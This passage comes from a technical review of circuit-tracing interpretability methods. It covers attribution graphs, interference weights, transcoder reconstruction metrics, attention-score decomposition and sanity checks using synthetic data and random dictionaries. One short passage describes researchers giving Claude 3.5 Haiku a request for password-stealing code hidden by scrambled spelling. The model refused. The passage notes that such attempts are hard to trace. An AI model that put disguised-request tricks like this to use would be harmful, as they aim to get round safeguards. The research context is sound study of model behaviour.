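People also decide which features to merge. Ameisen and colleagues could treat the three "Digital" features as one supernode because they had positive edges to the same later nodes, but a prompt about capital letters might require keeping them apart. The researchers had no single rule for merging. Depending on the claim they were making, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output, or had similar edges. They generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Software then computes the edges between supernodes by averaging over the members of the target group.

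They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the labour. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports that its automatic groups for the Dallas prompt resembled a set made by hand. This agreement is encouraging, but grouping by hand relies on judgement, so handmade groups are a poor standard of correctness.

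In the finished diagram for the acronym, three main paths lead to "DAG", one from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These promote "say DAG" and the output itself. The edge from a word to its letter represents attention heads that carry information from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers amplify it. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, for information that attention carries there without passing through another feature. Two more supernodes represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. The supernodes are drawn as similar boxes, although "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" contains only one.

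Finally, people choose which parts of the pruned graph to show in the published diagram, the version most readers see. They often leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how well these selections account for the output. They report a loss of about 20 per cent from pruning, but that figure applies to the graph before anyone selects from it, so the loss for the published diagrams is unknown.

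Sometimes people also have to add features. A graph includes only active features by default, so it omits a feature that others have suppressed, even if that suppression explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find these suppressed features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in a pair. This method works only when someone already suspects what kind of feature is missing.

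The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features and observing the effects.

### Why not read the connections once for all prompts?

Part of every virtual weight comes from the direct path through the residual stream and, unlike the part that depends on attention patterns, is the same on all prompts. For two features at the same position, this fixed part is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the directions that the source writes before the target reads. Researchers could in principle compute it for every pair of features to get a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

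The obstacle is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some connection. For example, with the red, green and blue directions in a plane, pure red changes the reading for green by −1/2. If red and green never occur together, this connection has no effect, but it still appears in the table of weights alongside the useful ones.

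In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks of this kind twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. In a more complicated toy model, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have solved the problem.

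The same seems to be true of real language models. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature for naming a game and found that many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. This is only suggestive, since those features might be active together in text outside the sample.

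Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clearer case in a one-layer model. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Large weights are not always misleading, however. The strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters.

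A graph for a single prompt avoids most of this interference. An inactive source has an activation of zero, so all its edges are zero, and inactive targets are not in the graph. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. Interference between two active features remains, but it is a real part of the model's computation on that prompt.

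Researchers can also try to clean up the general weights. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{adjusted}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Here $V_{st}$ is the fixed part of the virtual weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. This weighting removed many of the game feature's odd connections. But it can also inflate a tiny weight merely because two features often occur together, and it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time.

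Narrowing the subject to two-digit addition worked better, and most connections among the features active on it made sense. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

It is unclear how well this would scale to a whole model. Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer model, which has 2.9 million weights, as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They could delete the least effective 70 per cent with almost no harm to the model's predictions, but about 100 million connections remained. They suspect that a better filter would not remove enough connections and that a better set of units is needed.

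For now, most circuits describe single runs of a model. A report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote with researchers from five organisations compares attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it computes x + y in general. To learn the general method, researchers have to compare many graphs and work out what they have in common.

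### Open tools and replications

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models, and said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. On the website Neuronpedia, users can make graphs without writing code, and they had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint report. The library that Hanna and colleagues described in November 2025 handled models of up to 14 billion weights. Its entry in the Python software index, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, now lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion weights. For a small Qwen 3 model, Neuronpedia also offers graphs that include features for attention. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that read both images and text. The vision-language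 work still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B and again found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a node for California. So the finding is not limited to Claude, though two of the four researchers had also worked on the original method.

The company Goodfire ran a more independent test, using its own code to build and prune the graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which any number above 11 is a sensible completion. Earlier research had identified neurons in this model that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

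The graph did contain features that promote larger numbers, and finding them didn't require the elaborate experiments of the earlier research. But the result was messier than the one based on neurons. One feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, so it acted more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers. Another, the 14th most influential of 137, promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire's researchers skipped the supernode step and chose by hand which features to describe. They suggest that combining graphs from several prompts might remove some of the irrelevant features.

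## Measurements of how much of the computation is captured

Every attribution graph leaves out part of the model's computation, and researchers usually report how much as a percentage. "The fraction explained" can refer to the numbers in an activation, the quality of the model's predictions, its choice of next token, or the paths through a graph. A dictionary can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

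### Activations and predictions

The most direct measure compares an activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}.$$

Explained variance is roughly one minus this error, though the two can differ slightly because explained variance measures variation around the average activation. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5 per cent, averaged over layers, with an L0 of 88. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 per cent with an L0 of 235. The Haiku transcoder had nearly twice the error even though it had three times as many features and used almost three times as many on each token.

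These percentages depend on what the dictionary is trained to reconstruct. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained a dictionary on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B's average activation over each turn of a conversation. Its error was 0.097 on those averages but 1.799 on the activations of individual tokens, which is worse than reconstructing every activation as zero.

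Explained variance also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not those directions affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features for this direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

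A dictionary could explain over 90 per cent of the variance and still miss what matters for a task. In a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a component with only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a concept's vector produced most of the measured effect. When the researchers swapped this component for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else. The models are proprietary, and nobody seems to have replicated the experiment.

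Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The usual measure of prediction quality is the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. *Loss recovered* compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

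Suppose the original loss is 2, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, the reconstruction recovers 98 per cent of the difference. Replacing the activation with its average usually raises the loss less. If it raises the loss only to 4, the same reconstruction recovers 90 per cent. Researchers use both baselines.

Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison in 2024. They put the reconstructions of their 16-million-feature dictionary into GPT-4 and estimated that a model could reach the resulting loss with about 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. By the zero-ablation measure, the same dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. The two figures are consistent because even a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute late in training, so the last 2 per cent covers much of what distinguishes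 GPT-4 from a weaker model.

Next-token agreement is a simpler measure. It is the share of prompts on which the most likely next token stays the same after the substitution. Ameisen and colleagues report 50 per cent for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model. They replaced every MLP layer at once, without error nodes, and let the accumulating errors affect the attention patterns. The prompts were short passages from a varied collection of text. To leave out "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. The 50 per cent is therefore not an estimate of agreement on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

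### Completeness and replacement

Error nodes make every attribution graph match the original output, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on these nodes.

*Completeness* is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The *replacement score* is computed over whole paths to the output, each of which begins at either a prompt token or an error node. It is the share of total path strength that comes from paths beginning at a token.

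Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which promotes the output. At each of these three steps, 90 per cent of the input comes from the previous node and 10 per cent from an error node. Completeness is 0.90. The path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so the replacement score is 0.73. With six such steps, the replacement score would fall to 0.53, while completeness would still be 0.90.

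This helps explain a result on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues obtained a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. With a cross-layer transcoder of the same size, completeness was almost the same at 0.80, but the replacement score rose to 0.61. Cross-layer features make paths shorter. In the graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths have fewer chances to pass through an error node. If so, part of the gain comes from the shorter paths rather than from a better account of any single step.

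The scores for the telephone prompt are for the full graph. When researchers prune a graph, the features they remove also count as errors. The default setting cut the acronym graph to 55 nodes, which gave a completeness of 0.70. With 137 nodes, completeness would have been 0.83. So 30 per cent of the weighted input in the default graph comes from error nodes or pruned features.

A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee better graph scores. Der and colleagues compared an ordinary dictionary with a nested one, in which some features must also reconstruct the average over a turn. The nested dictionary had a slightly higher error on individual tokens (0.167 against 0.162) but scored highest on both completeness and replacement. Draye and colleagues tried training a transcoder directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy.

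The names "completeness" and "replacement" can also mislead. On Neuronpedia, a user can select part of a graph and merge its features into groups. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the two scores then count only the features in those groups, so a low score may mean that the user has grouped few features, even if the transcoder is good.

### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

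Two sets of figures from 2026 look much better than those from 2025. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for their transcoders of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports next-token agreement of 98.7 per cent for two Qwen 3 models and 97.3 per cent for two others, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

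| Source | Model and dictionary | Explained variance | Next-token agreement | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT | about 88% | 50% | 0.80 (one prompt) | 0.61 (one prompt) |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT | about 78% | – | – | – |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | 70–80% | – | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
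| Mao and colleagues | Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B, per-layer transcoders | – | 97.3–98.7% | – | – |

The figures of 50 and almost 99 per cent come from different tests, so they don't show that agreement rose by that much in a year. Mao and colleagues studied models that manage a memory: they extract facts from a conversation, decide what to do with the facts already stored, and answer questions from them. Each prompt ended with fixed formatting, and the researchers tested only the next token. In one of the three tasks, that token had to begin one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. A model often gives one token a very high probability in such a position, and Ameisen and colleagues had excluded tokens that their model predicted with high confidence. Mao and colleagues also used only 50 prompts for each task, so the gap between 98.7 and 97.3 per cent is two prompts out of 150.

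Mao and colleagues found no circuit for extracting or recalling facts in the smallest model, and they argue that the 98.7 per cent agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. That conclusion seems too strong, because matching outputs do not show that the features follow the model's own steps. The relevant computation could also lie in the attention patterns, which their circuits hold fixed.

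The figures from Draye and colleagues are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. Their transcoders explain less variance than the one for the 18-layer model but have higher graph scores. But the 0.61 comes from a single prompt, and GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are small models, each with its own data and depth. Scores also vary between prompts for the same model. One of Draye and colleagues' example graphs, for 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. A fair comparison of two dictionaries would need the same model, the same prompts and a similar L0.

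None of these scores measures whether a person who studies the graph comes to understand the answer. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that their graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. As Shi and colleagues note, this estimate is the researchers' own judgement, and Lindsey and colleagues called it difficult to quantify. It still matters to readers of their case studies, because those come mostly from the successful quarter.

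### What the error contains

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Engels and colleagues tested whether this error is random noise, which would need no explanation, using dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues review this work in detail. A linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error, averaged over its coordinates, depending on the dictionary. A similar formula for the squared length of the error accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in that quantity. The error therefore has structure, and a researcher can largely predict from an activation how badly the dictionary will reconstruct it.

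Predictable error does not necessarily contain missing concepts. If a dictionary found all the right features but made each of them 10 per cent too weak, the error would be exactly a tenth of the activation, and a linear formula would predict it perfectly. An L1 penalty causes this kind of shrinkage. But Engels and colleagues found that both the predictable part of the error and the rest made the model's predictions worse, each roughly in proportion to its size, so the error contains something that the model uses.

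Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of features. The formula gives 31 per cent for 16,384 features and 22 per cent for about a million. With an unlimited number it would give almost 19 per cent. That last figure is an extrapolation, and it applies to this way of training a dictionary, so a different method might do better. At a fixed L0, the growth of the dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error, and the rest stayed about the same size. The tokens that were hard for small dictionaries were also hard for large ones.

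Shi and colleagues list several possible reasons for a remainder that doesn't shrink. Some concepts may be too rare for training to find, which also happens in tests on synthetic data. Others may lie along curves, which a dictionary can only approximate with many straight directions. A model's count of the characters in a line appears to lie along such a curve. An activation may also contain a dense part that no small set of features could describe.

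Gao and colleagues found some support for this last idea by training dictionaries on random numbers. In their fits, making the dictionary ten times larger cut the reducible part of the error by about 45 per cent on GPT-2 Small's activations, but by only 9 per cent on the random numbers. If real activations contain a component that resembles random numbers, a larger dictionary would do little to capture it.

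On unusual prompts, error nodes can dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like it. This limits the method's usefulness for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, since such attempts often rely on strange text.

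### Missing attention circuits

Only errors in reconstructing the MLP layers lower the completeness and replacement scores. A path that passes through a frozen attention head counts as explained even if nobody knows why the head attended where it did. A graph could therefore score perfectly on both and still omit the main step of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output, meaning the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out that word, so it explains less here than earlier research on small models, which had already described a mechanism called induction, in which an attention head looks for the word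 that followed the last occurrence of the current one.

In a more serious example, the model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

To explain an attention pattern, researchers have to go back to how a head computes it. The head turns the vector at the current position into a *query* and the vector at each available position into a *key*. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and the head attends most to the positions with the highest scores. If each vector is a sum of features, the score breaks up into contributions from pairs of features, one on each side. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this out in the form

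$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \text{bias terms}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the current position, and $z'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the position the head might attend to. The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the features' directions after the head has converted them into a query and a key, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in each vector. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the fraction equals 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the dictionary leaves a reconstruction error, the score also includes terms for that error.

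Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025. For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found heads that carry "Aunt" to the word "Sally". The scores of these heads come mainly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Other heads then carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt. They attend to names, especially the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

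In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, which are active on the option with 1945. The heads tend to do this to some extent on any text, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues then tried to find out what activates the "correct answer" features. They found input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the connections between the two, so they could not fully explain how the model knows the date.

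Another of their prompts shows how much information the choice of head can carry. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, rather generic features on the word "banana" contribute to the answer but don't explain why the answers differ. They differ because one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

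The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, but they gave up the linear steps through the MLP layers that transcoders provide. Their breakdown also applies only to attention scores, while the attention a position receives depends on how its score compares with those at other positions. A position with a score of 3 gets 95 per cent of the attention if the only other position has a score of 0, but 12 per cent if the other position has a score of 5. A full explanation therefore has to cover the lower-scoring positions too, and the researchers still have to look for those by hand.

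The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With about a hundred active features at each of two positions, there are about 10,000 pairs for a single attention head. Finding rules that hold across prompts involves far more pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, which allow about 600 million pairs for each output feature. It cut these to 10,000 candidates by taking the 100 most relevant key features and the 100 best matching query features for each key feature.

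*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further so that its attention heads connect fewer positions. After this training, five query–key pairs carried 80 per cent of the connection between a group of "large" features and the output "small" in one graph about opposites. The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit. The simpler circuit describes the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align, without using a learned dictionary, and finds some in large language models that correspond to categories of meaning.

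These techniques are not yet a standard part of circuit tracing. Draye and colleagues' software still freezes attention when it builds a graph, and they list attention as an important next step.

### Features that stay inactive

A graph contains only active features, so the scores also don't account for any feature that another has switched off. Suppose a feature needs a total input of 1 to become active. Some features together contribute 4, and another contributes −5. The total is −1, so the feature stays at zero and the graph omits it and all its incoming edges. This omission does not affect the completeness and replacement scores, even if the answer depended on that feature being off.

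In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model makes up facts about someone, it may be because something wrongly suppressed these features.

Researchers can find such features by comparing pairs of prompts only if they already have a guess about them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search, which would remove the active features one at a time and list the inactive features that then become active. In the example, removing the feature that contributes −5 would reveal the hidden feature. If two features each contributed −5, removing either one would leave a total of −1, so the search would miss the hidden feature.

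## Tests on synthetic data, random dictionaries and untrained models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use controls to test how much a dictionary's good scores show. They build artificial activations from features they chose themselves and see whether a dictionary finds them. To limit what can be learned, they also fix part of the dictionary at random or give the language model random weights, then see whether the usual scores fall. A score that stays high under these limits is poor evidence that a dictionary has learned anything.

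### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 true features, each a random direction of length 1. Every activation was a sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ is its strength, and $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. On average, 20 features were active. In one version of the data all features were equally common. In a more realistic version, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. The researchers gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so both settings were exactly right.

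To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each true feature and the dictionary direction closest to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted the features with a similarity above 0.8. Random directions would rarely score that high, since the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically reaches only about 0.35.

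With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. A Matryoshka autoencoder has a nested dictionary, whose earlier parts must reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

High explained variance and low recovery can occur together because the dictionaries found almost exclusively the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for nearly 60 per cent of all feature activations, so a dictionary that learned only those would already explain much of the variance.

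But this can't be the reason when every feature is equally common. On those data, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves fewer other descriptions of the data that training could settle on.

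TopK's success also depends on how many features it keeps per activation. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) studied recovery on artificial data with 128 true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing the 2026 version of that paper, report that TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 features per activation and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. A feature counted as recovered if it was matched with a similarity of at least 0.9.

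Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this mistake. In a small experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), when TopK kept 4 features per activation, it recovered all 22 that the model represented well. When it kept 13, it recovered 11 per cent, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. With a real language model, researchers don't know the right number of features to keep.

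Chen and colleagues designed a training method that does not require choosing this number. It adjusts each feature's bias until the feature is active about as often as planned. They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature if the activations follow their statistical model. However, the method is sensitive to the choice of planned frequencies. It recovered 100 per cent of the features when the planned frequencies covered the true ones, and 3.9 per cent when they did not.

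One objection to these experiments is that concepts in language are not independent random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore used a larger test with 16,384 features, some of them correlated, in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a general one, such as "dog", is active too. The dictionaries had only 4,096 features, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer features than the models they are trained on.

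Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well each dictionary feature detected its closest true feature, using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88 out of 1, while classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97. Every concept in the synthetic data is a direction by construction, so concepts with some other shape can't explain the failures.

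The matching pursuit design reconstructed the data best but was among the poor performers at recovering the true features. It picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true directions overlap more, the design explained more of the variance but got worse at recovering the true features. They conclude that a more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps to reduce reconstruction error without finding the true features.

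*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports better results for an alternative to the ordinary autoencoder. In two tests with about 12,000 true features, its sparse-coding method scored at least 0.98 on two measures of recovery, while a TopK autoencoder scored between 0.05 and 0.46. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, but the autoencoder did not recover them well. It also explained less than half of the variance, so in these tests poor recovery was accompanied by poor reconstruction.

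Synthetic tests do not yet rank designs consistently. Matryoshka had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, but when Korznikov and colleagues tried their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last and TopK came first. The two groups used different sparsity settings and measures of recovery, either of which could have changed the order.

### Dictionaries with random parts

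Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 features and compared them with three kinds of partly random dictionary, trained on the same data in the same order:

- In the *Frozen Decoder*, the directions that features add to the reconstruction stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts the encoder, and so determines when each feature is active.
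- In the *Frozen Encoder*, the vectors that detect features stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder*, training adjusts everything, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They compared the dictionaries on reconstruction and three other tasks. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a feature's label, which texts activate the feature. Probing measures how well the best single feature in the dictionary sorts texts by a property such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature activations between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

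The results below are for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained dictionaries: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures take the best baseline for each task. The probing score belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the other two to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single baseline achieved all three. (For interpretability, the table has the 0.88 that they report specifically for BatchTopK.)

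The baselines also differ in how much they can learn. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 shows that learned *directions* add little to this task, but what the encoder learns may still matter. The researchers also drew its random directions to vary in the same way as real activations. When they drew directions uniformly at random instead, the score was 0.67.

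The Frozen Encoder is the harder test for these two tasks, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.64, and about 30 per cent of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. It is still surprising that so many features could plausibly be labelled when the vectors that detect them were random. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a given concept by chance, and the probing task selects exactly those.

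Directions in the Soft-Frozen Decoder can still change substantially during training. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with something learned, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given concept, but a similarity of 0.6 could be enough to do well on these tasks.

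They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which restricts the learned part to about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence for their argument than the original comparison, since the probing and editing scores barely changed even though the stricter limit removed most of the remaining freedom to learn.

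The causal editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that did nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second, so it would score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to useless, and the trained dictionary's 0.72 is much better. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The baselines came close there mainly because the trained dictionaries hardly worked.

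With three training runs per dictionary, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training usually improved the scores, but often by less than one would expect if high scores required learned features.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with the same models before training. They also replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start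 and end of the model.

As a further control, they fed noise into a trained model by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors.

For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while those of the noise control were close to chance. The trained and random versions often had similar reconstruction scores. The overlap in interpretability scores was smaller in small models, and the random versions of Pythia-70M scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had already found in 2023 that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

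An untrained model can have features that are easy to label because it still turns the same word into the same vector every time, and a feature that detects one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has only a few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of the same few entries along new directions. A dictionary can find this structure even though the random model does no useful computation with it. In other toy experiments, random networks made even plain noise easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

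One measure separated the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models. In random models it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

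High entropy alone does not show that a feature has an abstract meaning. Features in the noise control had high entropy because they were active on many tokens, but their labels were poor. The features of random models had good labels but mostly responded to one token or a few. Only the later layers of trained models had features with both good labels and a wide spread of tokens.

Loss recovered did not help compare the trained and random models, because it has a clear meaning only for the trained one. A random model predicts text badly whether or not a dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations.

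### Weak metrics and meaningless features

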